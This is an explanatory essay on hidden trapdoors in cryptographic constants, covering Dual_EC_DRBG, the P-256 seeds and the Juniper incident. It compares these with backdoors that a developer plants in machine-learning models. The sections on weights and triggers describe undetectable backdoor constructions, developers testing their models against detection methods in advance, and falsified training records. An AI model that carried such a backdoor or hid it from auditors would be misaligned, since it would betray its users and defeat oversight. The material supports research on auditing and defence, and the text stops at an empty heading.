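# Openly justified constants, Dual_EC_DRBG and checking a trained model for a developer's backdoor

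## Hidden trapdoors in constants and backdoors in models

Many technical systems depend on numbers that one party picks and everyone else has to use. A standards body publishes the constants of an encryption method, and device makers copy them into their products. A company trains a machine-learning model and releases its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, and other companies build services on them. In both cases, the party that picked the numbers may know something about them that nobody else can find out by examining them.

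A secret relation of this kind in a cryptographic constant is called a trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can break the system. The counterpart in a model is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone put there on purpose. A trigger, which is a particular input or change to an input, activates the backdoor.

Cryptographers faced the problem of hidden backdoors before AI developers did. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006 with an unexplained constant and withdrew in 2014. To avoid such cases, cryptographers usually prefer constants whose derivation anyone can retrace. Some AI developers now publish their models' weights, and a few also publish the data and code behind them. This raises the question of whether openness can clear a model of suspicion as it can, within limits, clear a constant.

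### Elliptic curves and the discrete logarithm

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, plus one extra point that serves as zero. Cryptographers restrict x and y to the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a large prime p, and compare the two sides of the equation only by their remainders after division by p. The curve is then a finite set of points rather than a smooth line.

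The curve is useful because there is a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. On a smooth curve, the line through the two points meets the curve at a third place, and reflecting that place across the horizontal axis gives the sum. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent at that point instead. The same rule, written as algebra, works with remainders. Adding k copies of a point P gives the multiple kP.

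A small example is the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo p = 17. If P = (5, 1), then 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6) and 7P = (0, 6). The curve has 19 points, including the zero point, and the multiples of P reach all of them before repeating.

Computing kP takes little work even when k is enormous, because repeated doubling quickly reaches large multiples: P, 2P, 4P, 8P and so on. If k has 256 binary digits, 255 doublings and at most 255 additions are enough. The reverse task is to recover k, called the discrete logarithm of kP, from P and kP. On the toy curve, anyone can list the multiples and see that (0, 6) is the seventh. A curve in everyday use has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the general attacks by which cryptographers have long rated such curves take roughly the square root of that number, 2¹²⁸ steps. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that people believed a 256-bit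 curve gave 128 bits of security, the field's shorthand for that number of steps.

Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and in December 2026 there was new reason to doubt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without naming any. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of such systems, but withheld their methods. The NSA also told operators which algorithms to look for, and its list includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones. From this list, the engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already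 favoured the larger curves and the list might look the same without any new attack. Cook reports an unconfirmed rumour that the security of a 256-bit curve has dropped from 128 bits to about 85, at which level an attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion on rough estimates.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. A trapdoor depends on a relation that takes much less work to know for the person who set it up than for everyone else. Someone who publishes two points P and Q as constants can pick k first and then compute Q = kP, so they already know the discrete logarithm. Everyone else sees two ordinary points and has to mount an attack to find k.

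The company Certicom set public contests in computing discrete logarithms. The setter of a "random" contest could know the answer beforehand, so *Rigidity*, from the curve-rating site SafeCurves, recounts that Certicom fixed both points by a rule that left it no room to choose the answer. With two constants, one party may know the relation between them, but a single point offers no comparable advantage. If some special point W made discrete logarithms easy, they would be easy for every base point, because the logarithm of Q to base P is the logarithm of Q to base W divided by that of P to base W. A separate worry is that the curve's designer may have tried many curves and kept one that is weak against an attack nobody else knows.

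Designers address both worries with nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, named after the conjuror's gesture. The designer takes the constant from a source that plainly existed beforehand and that nobody could have manipulated. The cipher Blowfish, for example, fills its starting tables with the first digits of pi. Using the first digits matters because a designer who took digits from deep inside pi could have tried a million starting places and kept the one that suited a secret attack. Those million alternatives would give about 20 bits of designer's freedom, a measure of how many choices a designer could have made and still defended in public. A constant is therefore well justified only if its source is innocent and the designer had few ways of using that source.

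Computers draw keys and other secret values from random-number generators, which are ordinary deterministic programs. A generator holds a number, called its internal state, that it never outputs. At each request, it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including keys that other people believe to be secret.

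The coefficients of NIST's elliptic curves come from hashing numbers called curve seeds, which the NSA had supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by reprogramming the procedure, which starts a common generator called drand48 from the clock time, on dates in 1997 and 1998, and reads off its bytes. Nearly thirty years later, the starting time was enough to reproduce the seeds. A generator meant for secrets has to keep outsiders from working back from its outputs to its state, but a trapdoor in its constants can give one party that ability.

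### Weights, training and triggers

A machine-learning model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A program called the training code sets the weights. It starts with random weights, runs the formula on examples from the training data, measures how far the answers are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The random choices, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples, come from a generator that the developer starts with a single number, the training seed. The same data, code and seed should give the same weights, apart from small differences in how machines do arithmetic. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a large model has billions of them, so no developer could give a reason for each one the way a cryptographer can for a constant.

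*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a loan classifier, a model that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount and answers yes or no. The bank tests the classifier on past applications it had held back, and the answers are accurate. But the firm has built it so that a tiny alteration to the form, say in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces a yes. The firm can then sell customers a service that "cleans" their applications by making this alteration.

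The bank's test has almost no chance of catching this. Suppose the secret mark is a particular pattern of 40 binary digits scattered over the form, and those digits are otherwise close to random. There are about a trillion possible patterns, so the chance that a million ordinary test applications include a marked one is roughly one in a million. The classifier could score perfectly on all the rest. Accuracy is an average over the kinds of applications customers normally send, and the developer chooses a trigger that those applications almost never contain.

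A fixed mark is only the simplest kind of trigger. In the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret for the trainer, called the backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The change may differ from one input to the next, so a checker who searches for a single recurring mark may be searching for one that doesn't exist.

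### The developer as the adversary

The adversary here is the developer, who controls the data, the code and the seed, and knows the trigger. Developers expect other people to inspect what they release, so they can prepare by trying published detection methods on their own models first.

Much of the research on backdoors considers a different case, in which an outsider slips poisoned examples into an honest developer's data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, distinguishes a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data from a model provider who is the attacker and releases weights that already contain the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly distinguishes an attacker who posts a poisoned dataset on a public site from a hired trainer who returns a compromised model and keeps the trigger.

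The value of the evidence depends on whether an outsider or the developer planted the backdoor. An outsider usually controls only a small part of the data, and the backdoor may not survive a training run that someone else designed. An honest developer can help the checker by handing over the data, searching it for odd examples, or retraining without the suspect part. A dishonest developer can go through the same steps without revealing how it trained the model. For example, the dataset it publishes may not be the one it used, and the log may describe a run that never took place. A method that catches poisoned data in an honest developer's files may therefore have no poisoned data to find when the developer is hiding the backdoor.

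An honest and fully documented training run will still carry a backdoor into the weights if the public data already contained it, and in that case even the developer does not know the trigger.

### What a checker holds and what it can conclude

A checker may have only the model's answers to work with, as when someone uses a model over the internet. This can also be true of someone who has the model file. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes the checker has downloaded a model from a public site but can only send it inputs and read the outputs.

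A checker who has the weights can look inside the model as it computes, compare it with other models, or alter it and see what changes. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a typical auditor of this kind, who has the model and a small set of clean examples but not the training data. The auditor doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what the trigger would be.

The fullest access adds the record of training: the data, the code, the seed and the intermediate results. The weights and data alone are not such a record, because they don't show that the weights came from that data. The record includes the seed because, in one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the random choices.

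The usual labels for these levels don't have fixed meanings. Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what the person looking for the backdoor can see, and their white-box checker receives both the weights and the training data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, applies the same words to attackers as well as defenders, and classes a defender with weights but no data as "gray-box". A detection method described as "white-box" may therefore need training data that an open-weight release doesn't include.

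Whatever access the checker has to the model, a check can conclude that the checker found a backdoor, that the checker found none, or that none can exist. The first conclusion is the most solid because anyone can try the trigger and watch the answer change. But ordinary models also have inputs on which a tiny change flips the answer, called adversarial examples, which nobody planted. A checker therefore also needs some evidence of intent to call such a weakness a backdoor.

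How much a clean test result should reassure a buyer depends on how likely the test was to catch a backdoor. Suppose a buyer puts the probability of a backdoor at p and runs a test that catches a share d of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 10 per cent, a test that catches nine backdoors in ten lowers it to about 1.1 per cent, while a test that catches one in ten lowers it only to about 9.1 per cent.

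Nobody knows d for a backdoor planted by a developer who expects inspection. Researchers measure d on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, while such a developer can keep whichever backdoor passes. For some kinds of network, d can be close to zero for every possible test. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that are almost undetectable even with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights.

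Cryptographers have long worked with this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI write in the same statement that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" and that the weaknesses they found "have always existed". Both claims are true. Years of failed attacks are a good reason to rely on a system, but they don't prove that no attack exists.

To show that no backdoor can exist, a checker needs an argument that covers every possible trigger, including those nobody has thought of. One way is to prove mathematically how the model behaves on all inputs, but this first requires an exact statement of the right answers, which is hard to give for a loan decision and much harder for a conversation. The other way is to show that the designer had no opportunity to insert a trapdoor, which is why people trust nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers such as the digits of pi without searching them for one.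 For a model, this would take evidence about the training run showing that the developer had no opportunity to plant anything. Even a complete argument of this kind rules out only deliberate tampering. A constant from an innocent source can still be weak by accident, and SafeCurves acknowledges this about the curves it approves.

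## Dual_EC_DRBG: an unexplained constant in a random-number standard

In June 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, a standard containing four random-number generators. Three use hash functions or ciphers to stretch a short secret into a long stream of output. The fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses elliptic-curve arithmetic, which makes it hundreds of times slower. It needs two points, P and Q, as constants. P is the usual base point of NIST's curve P-256, whose coefficients came from one of the NSA's curve seeds. NIST printed Q without explaining where it came from.

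### How one output can reveal the next state

The generator's internal state is a number s of up to 256 binary digits. If x(A) stands for the x-coordinate of a point A, each step consists of two calculations:

- output: r = x(sQ), with the top 16 bits removed
- next state: s′ = x(sP)

Suppose for a moment that the generator released r whole. An observer could put r into the curve equation, solve for y, and recover the point sQ or its mirror image −sQ. This would do no harm by itself, because getting from sQ to s means solving a discrete logarithm. But the observer doesn't need s. Anyone who knows a number e with P = eQ can get from sQ to sP with one multiplication:

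e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, from which the observer can compute every later output but not the earlier ones. An observer who obtains −sP instead can do the same, because −sP and sP have the same x-coordinate.

The small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, which has 19 points, is enough to show the attack. Let P = (5, 1), and let the designer choose Q = 7P = (0, 6). The designer then knows e = 11, because 11Q = 77P = P (77 is one more than a multiple of 19). If the state is 3, the generator outputs x(3Q) = 6 and moves to the state x(3P) = 10. The designer sees only the 6, finds that the point (6, 3) lies on the curve, and computes 11 × (6, 3) = (10, 6). The designer now knows that the new state is 10 and that the next output will be x(10Q) = 16.

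The real generator discards the top 16 bits of each x-coordinate and outputs the other 240, which make 30 bytes. Sixteen bits can take only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, so the holder of e can try them all. About half of the resulting numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 points. Multiplying each point by e gives a candidate for the next state, and the holder of e keeps the candidate that correctly predicts the bytes that follow. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, tested this with a Q they had made and reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment.

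Each additional bit the generator discarded would have doubled the number of values an attacker had to try. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half of the x-coordinate, which would leave 2¹²⁸ values.

### Warnings before publication

The generator came from the NSA. In 2003 it entered the drafts of X9, a US committee that writes standards for the financial industry. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that in the same year the US delegation to ISO, the international standards body, objected to a nearly finished standard on random numbers. The delegation offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q, and ISO adopted the generator in 2005.

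X9's draft of June 2004 described the generator in full. A month later Don Johnson of Entrust presented it at a NIST workshop and justified its slowness by the "increased assurance" it offered. In October John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of SP 800-90, emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that "Q is (in essence) the public key for some random private key". Such a private key is a number d with Q = dP, and anyone who has d can immediately compute e. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q in the same way as a standard base point, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly. Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

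Others soon worked out the trapdoor. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom filed a provisional patent application that explained how to use and prevent it. Ferguson raised it with the X9 group that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

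NIST released its own draft on 16 December 2005 and gave the public until 1 February 2006 to comment. In March Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was measurably biased. The cause is again the small number of missing bits. Some 30-byte outputs have slightly more valid completions than others and therefore appear slightly more often. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put an attacker's advantage in guessing the next bits at about 0.1 per cent in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering. This bias is of little use to an eavesdropper, but it is far too large for a cryptographic generator. In May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, researchers in Eindhoven, improved the attack and concluded that the generator was insecure.

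In March 2006, Brown published a more favourable result, a proof that the generator's points look random to anyone who cannot solve a well-studied problem on the curve. The proof assumed that Q was a random point, and Brown included a comment on the danger if it was not. Users could not know how the NSA had chosen the Q in the draft, so the proof gave them no assurance about it. Brown later described the patent and this comment as quiet ways of making the trapdoor publicly known, and had expected X9 and NIST to drop the default points once others publicised the trapdoor more widely.

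NIST issued the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias or changing the NSA's points. Dropping more bits would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor useless. The patent application, which fully described the trapdoor, appeared online on 27 July, but hardly anyone noticed it.

### The 2007 talk and the limits of proof

Shumow and Ferguson brought the trapdoor to wide attention in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They claimed that the generator's security depended on a single discrete logarithm, which its designer might already know. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting anything.

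Outsiders could learn nothing more from the mathematics. P-256 has a prime number of points, so every nonzero point is a multiple of every other, and an e exists for any Q the designer could have chosen. A designer who picks d at random and publishes Q = dP is equally likely to get any possible point, and so is an honest designer who picks Q at random, so no test of Q can distinguish the two cases, however much computing power the tester has.

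That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that whoever produced the constants could have the secret numbers. Perhaps nobody had them, he wrote, but neither NIST nor anyone else could prove it. He advised against using the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied in a letter that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

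NIST's statement was accurate, but this kind of trapdoor would leave no evidence for NIST to find. Only someone who held e could settle the matter, by publishing it or by predicting a stranger's output. An outsider could also obtain e by solving the discrete logarithm, and a very well-funded one might now be able to do so if the rumours of December 2026 about weaker 256-bit curves are right. But an outsider's discovery of e would not show whether the NSA had known it since 2003, because an honestly chosen Q has an e too.

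### Why almost nobody replaced Q

Users could have protected themselves by generating a new Q, hashing a public string and using the result as the x-coordinate of a point. Nobody can make a good hash function yield the x-coordinate of a chosen multiple of P, so whoever generates Q this way doesn't learn e, and anyone can repeat the procedure to check it. Kelsey stated in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the points can be chosen in a way that lets the chooser prove they don't know a trapdoor.

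NIST knew of this remedy before it published the standard. In the December 2013 slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey called new, verifiably random default points the "obvious choice". NIST kept the old points because at least one vendor had already built a product with them, and it put the procedure for making new ones in an appendix as an option.

NIST discouraged implementers from using the option. *The basic back door* (2014), from the Project Bullrun website, where Bernstein, Lange and other cryptographers collected their findings, quotes the relevant rules. NIST advised implementers to keep the published points "to avoid using potentially weak points" and required extra self-tests from anyone who did not. More importantly, it required the published points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. NIST's procedures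 for testing the generator also covered only those points.

A vendor that sold to federal agencies therefore had to choose between using a Q it could trust and getting the certificate it needed. Vendors without government customers had little reason to choose such a slow generator, and those who wanted to avoid the trapdoor could use one of the other three. Schneier had guessed that most implementers would not generate new points, and Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used the procedure.

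The certification rule also weakens the NSA's main public defence. Richard George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive branch, said in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator only for its own use, and had told the standard's authors to let everyone else use whatever parameters they liked. The appendix allowed other parameters, but the certification rule did not. The rule was already in the June 2004 draft, before there was an appendix, so it may have begun as routine standardisation. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the rule.

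### The 2013 reports and RSA

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The documents described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to break, partly by influencing standards. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. The article did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but it said that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007, a description that matches only Dual_EC_DRBG.

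This was the first substantial evidence about the NSA's intentions. It was still only documentary and circumstantial, and nobody has published e. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014, considered it "highly likely" that the generator contained an NSA trapdoor.

The reports also drew attention to how many products still included the generator. NIST had certified more than 50 cryptographic modules that contained it, although many used another generator by default. Dual_EC_DRBG was the default in BSAFE, a library that RSA Security sold to other software makers. That September, RSA advised its customers to stop using the default. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred or default generator in BSAFE.

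In *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, Green calls RSA's response to that report an unclear partial denial, and accepts that RSA could have chosen the generator innocently, since it was a NIST standard. At RSA's 2014 conference, its chairman, Art Coviello, said that by then the company was selling its encryption tools mostly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default allowed it to meet government certification requirements. This is a good reason to use a generator from SP 800-90, but it doesn't explain why RSA preferred the slowest of the four, six years after researchers had publicly shown how a trapdoor in it would work. RSA removed the generator from its products after the 2013 reports, according to iTnews in *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*.

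### NIST's withdrawal and review

NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the September reports. On 21 April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final revision on 24 June 2015.

NIST also asked outside experts to examine what had gone wrong and gave them internal records and long briefings. Their individual assessments appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST told the experts it had left the generator largely unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and a trapdoor seemed unlikely. One NIST employee said the agency should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, instead of asking whether there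 was one.

The second question would have been much easier to answer. By 2005 NIST knew that the designer could have kept e, and it could have rejected the constant for that reason without knowing anything about the NSA's intentions.

Felten found that NIST had honestly believed there was no trapdoor, but had deferred to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. He called this trust a serious mistake, and argued that it would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been innocent, because the appearance of a trapdoor discouraged people from adopting the standard. Vint Cerf, another of the experts, thought NIST was probably too hard on itself. Both noted that NIST depended on the NSA's expertise. This is supported by an internal draft in which Kelsey asked for someone, possibly from the NSA, to check a passage on elliptic curves that was beyond Kelsey's own competence.

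By 2015 NIST had committed to naming NSA co-authors, responding publicly to every public comment, and requiring open analysis of NSA-designed algorithms. It also planned to hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought the procedural changes might help but would mostly not be enough to prevent a repeat, and put more hope in a changed culture and independent expertise.

### How well the trapdoor would have worked

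A trapdoor in a generator is useful only to an eavesdropper who sees enough of the output. The obvious target was TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When a connection opens, the server sends some random values unencrypted and uses others to make secret keys. If one generator produces both, an eavesdropper with the trapdoor may be able to work out the secret values from the public ones.

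In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on four versions of widely used software. They did not have the e for NIST's points, so they replaced the constants in each library with their own, which took a lot of reverse engineering in the commercial products. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they then recovered the generator's state from the public part of a connection. The times below are for the worst case.

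| Library | What the attacker had to work with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | More than 30 consecutive bytes of output | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 consecutive bytes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 28 bytes, from an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | One connection only | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after repair | Extra input known except for the microsecond | 0.02 minutes |
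| OpenSSL, after repair | Process number also unknown | 83 minutes |

Most of the differences come from incidental programming choices. BSAFE for C released a complete 30-byte block, so the attacker had to guess only the 16 missing bits and where the block began. The Java version released 28 bytes of a 32-byte coordinate, leaving 32 bits to guess, or about 65,000 times as many candidates. OpenSSL mixed extra values, such as the time and a counter, into the state at each request, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled the 83-minute attack time.

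OpenSSL's certified module also had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual_EC_DRBG at all, so probably few people, if any, had ever used the generator there. The certification process had not caught the bug, and the team had to fix it before they could attack the module.

Checkoway and colleagues estimated that even the slower attacks typically used between $0.00001 and $1 of electricity. In some configurations, breaking one connection also gave them the server's long-term signing key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. George said in May 2014 that nobody had met his challenge to generate new parameters and carry out the attack in practice, but the team had posted these results a month earlier.

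The experiments assume an attacker who already has e, so they measure how useful a trapdoor would be and do not provide evidence that the NSA had one. They also do not establish how many connections were exposed. The team contacted 8 million web servers and found only 386 that showed the identifying mark BSAFE for Java leaves by default.

A later change would have made the attacker's work easier. The 2006 version of the generator mixed any extra input into the state before updating it, which often broke the link between one request's output and the next request's state. In March 2007 NIST added another update at the end of each request, which restored the link for an attacker who could guess the extra input. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler order of steps would have done this without helping the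 holder of e.

The other change was Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS under which each side would send more random data unencrypted. An NSA employee co-wrote the 2008 proposal, and the Defense Department requested and funded it. Seeing at least 32 bytes instead of 28 would cut the attacker's work on P-256 from about 2³¹ multiplications to 2¹⁵. The proposal's stated reason was that the public random values should be twice as long as the security level. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no way that this improved security, and suggested that the NSA either wrongly believed it did or wanted to make the attack easier. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal. Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE for Java, but the code was switched off, and they had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it switched on.

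### Juniper and the replaced constant

The clearest case of someone exploiting the generator's design involved a different Q. Juniper Networks sells devices that run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links between a company's offices or to its remote staff. In October 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, with a Q of its own. ScreenOS could still get its FIPS certificate because Juniper certified it with an older generator, X9.31. After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured its customers that they were safe because it had generated its own points and because X9.31 processed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG before anything else used it.

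In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software to find out what had happened. An intruder had changed Juniper's source code some time before the releases of August and September 2012. The intruder replaced Q and the stored answers that the device uses to test its generator, and needed to change nothing else. Juniper then distributed the altered constant in official releases for more than three years.

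Juniper's second safeguard had never worked. The routine meant to run X9.31 counted its steps with a variable that another routine had already set to the loop's final value, so the loop never ran and the device sent raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The devices also send a random value unencrypted, and the 2008 release had lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes, so the old length would have blocked the attack. As far as the team could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. To confirm the result, the team bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew the secret, and decrypted individual VPN connections from recorded traffic.

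No test of the output could have exposed the replacement, because the numbers look equally random under either Q to anyone without the secret. The accredited laboratory that examined ScreenOS for certification had not noticed that X9.31 never ran, although this fault was visible in the code.

Juniper first put its own Q back. The company committed to removing the generator only after the press covered the team's findings. It never explained how it had made that Q, despite public questions and a congressional hearing, so its customers couldn't tell whether the first repair had shut everyone out or had shut out only the intruder and restored access for anyone who held a trapdoor to Juniper's Q.

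## NIST P-256 and Curve25519: two ways of choosing a curve

After the press reports of September 2013, distrust of Dual_EC_DRBG spread to the elliptic curves in NIST's other standards. Schneier wrote that month that he no longer trusted the constants in elliptic-curve systems and believed the NSA had manipulated them. The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG involved the point Q, not the curve P-256. P-256 and NIST's other "P" curves raise a separate worry because their equations come from seeds the NSA supplied without explanation. Nobody has shown a trapdoor or any other deliberate weakness in these curves.

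Rigging a curve would also have been much harder than rigging Q, which took a single multiplication. The NSA would have needed a method, known only to the agency, of breaking certain elliptic curves. Anyone who rediscovered that method could also use it against P-256, whereas only someone who holds e can exploit Q. Valsorda makes this point in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* about the seeds, which are inputs to a public hash function and not keys that one party can hold.

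### How a seed became P-256

P-256 is the curve y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1. NIST chose the form of the prime and the coefficient −3 because they speed up the arithmetic. The remaining coefficient, b, is a 77-digit number with no visible pattern.

The X9 committee, which first standardised the curve, wanted a coefficient with no pattern. In 1997 cryptographers learned of a very fast attack on curves that have exactly p points. Such curves are extremely rare and easy to avoid, but committee members wondered which other special curves might be weak, as *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports. The committee decided to include some curves chosen at random, which were unlikely to belong to any special class.

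Anyone choosing a curve at random had to count the points on each candidate, because the standard attacks are much faster when that number has only small factors. Koblitz and Menezes write that counting points was still a formidable task in 1997, and that an NSA representative offered to supply suitable curves. Bernstein and Lange question this explanation in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (2024). They cite a 1998 paper whose program tested 3,569 curves of nearly the same size in 52 hours on one PC and found 16 with a prime number of points.

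To stop the NSA from handing over a curve of its choice, the committee required b to be derived using the hash function SHA-1. The procedure starts from a 160-bit seed, which for P-256 is c49d3608 86e70493 6a6678e1 139d26b7 819f7e90 in hexadecimal. SHA-1 produces only 160 bits at a time, so the procedure hashes both the seed and the seed plus one, then joins the results into a longer number c. The coefficient b is then a solution of b²c = −27 modulo p. If the curve has an unsuitable number of points, the designer discards the seed and tries another. Koblitz and Menezes estimate that about one curve in 256 has a prime number of points.

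Anyone can repeat the hashing and confirm that the seed leads to the coefficient b. A designer who knew of one weak curve could not have started from its coefficient and worked backwards to a seed, because nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen SHA-1 output.

But a designer could still have tried many seeds, as the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out in 1999, shortly after NIST announced the curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, he wrote, the agency could try about a million random seeds to find one that produced a weak curve. That seed would still pass the public check.

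In its standard, the committee nevertheless described the curves as "verifiably at random" and called the check a proof. Bernstein and Lange object that the check proves nothing about randomness, and the BADA55 Research Team adds that the curves would pass even if nobody had used randomness to make the seeds. NIST more accurately described the check as confirming only that b was derived from the seed using SHA-1.

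### How large a weakness a cheat would have needed

Koblitz and Menezes argue that a search through seeds could succeed only if an implausibly large number of curves were weak. There are roughly 2²⁵⁷ different curves modulo a given 256-bit prime, and about 2²⁴⁹ of them have a prime number of points. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, it would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find one, and about 2²⁰⁹ curves would be weak. Koblitz and Menezes think it highly unlikely that academic researchers would have missed a family that large. They knew of no new weak class since 1997 among curves over prime fields, the type that includes P-256.

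Bernstein and Lange then described a way of cheating that needs far fewer weak curves. It uses isogenies, which are maps between curves with the same number of points. Someone who can compute a suitable isogeny from P-256 to a weak curve can transfer a discrete-logarithm problem to that curve and solve it there, even if P-256 itself has no recognisable weakness.

The cheat generates about 2⁶¹ weak curves and, separately, about 2⁶¹ curves from seeds, keeping only those with a prime number of points. The number of points can take about 2¹²² prime values, so the cheat can expect one weak curve and one seeded curve to have the same number. The cheat then follows a chain of isogenies from each of these two curves until the chains meet. With this method, the secret attack has to work on only 2⁶¹ curves instead of 2²⁰⁹.

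Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the technical difficulty, but replied that the method would take at least 2⁸⁶ operations on single bits, which was "almost certainly" more than the NSA could manage in 1997. Bernstein and Lange calculated from the specifications of Intel's Pentium II that half a million of these chips could have done the work in a year for a few hundred million dollars, roughly a tenth of the agency's budget. Because 2⁸⁶ is a minimum, the true cost may have been higher, but the NSA could probably have afforded the minimum.

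The disagreement is then about whether the NSA knew of any weak curves that outsiders still haven't found. Bernstein and Lange see no reason a large class of weak curves should be easier to find than a small one. Researchers find weak curves by working on particular lines of attack, and one of the first classes they found, the curves with exactly p points, is tiny. Most people with the relevant skills now work on other topics.

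Koblitz and Menezes also point out that the NSA's defensive branch generated the curves in the 1990s, while most of what Snowden revealed happened after 2001. In 2005 the agency approved P-256 for protecting classified government communications. If it had known of a weakness, it would have been exposing American secrets to any other country that found it. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended list in 2015, but it kept the larger P-384, whose seed was equally unexplained.

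This is a strong argument against deliberate sabotage, but it is about motives and cannot rule out a weakness. Koblitz and Menezes themselves recommend moving to newer curves, partly because these are faster and partly to end the suspicion.

### Where the seeds came from

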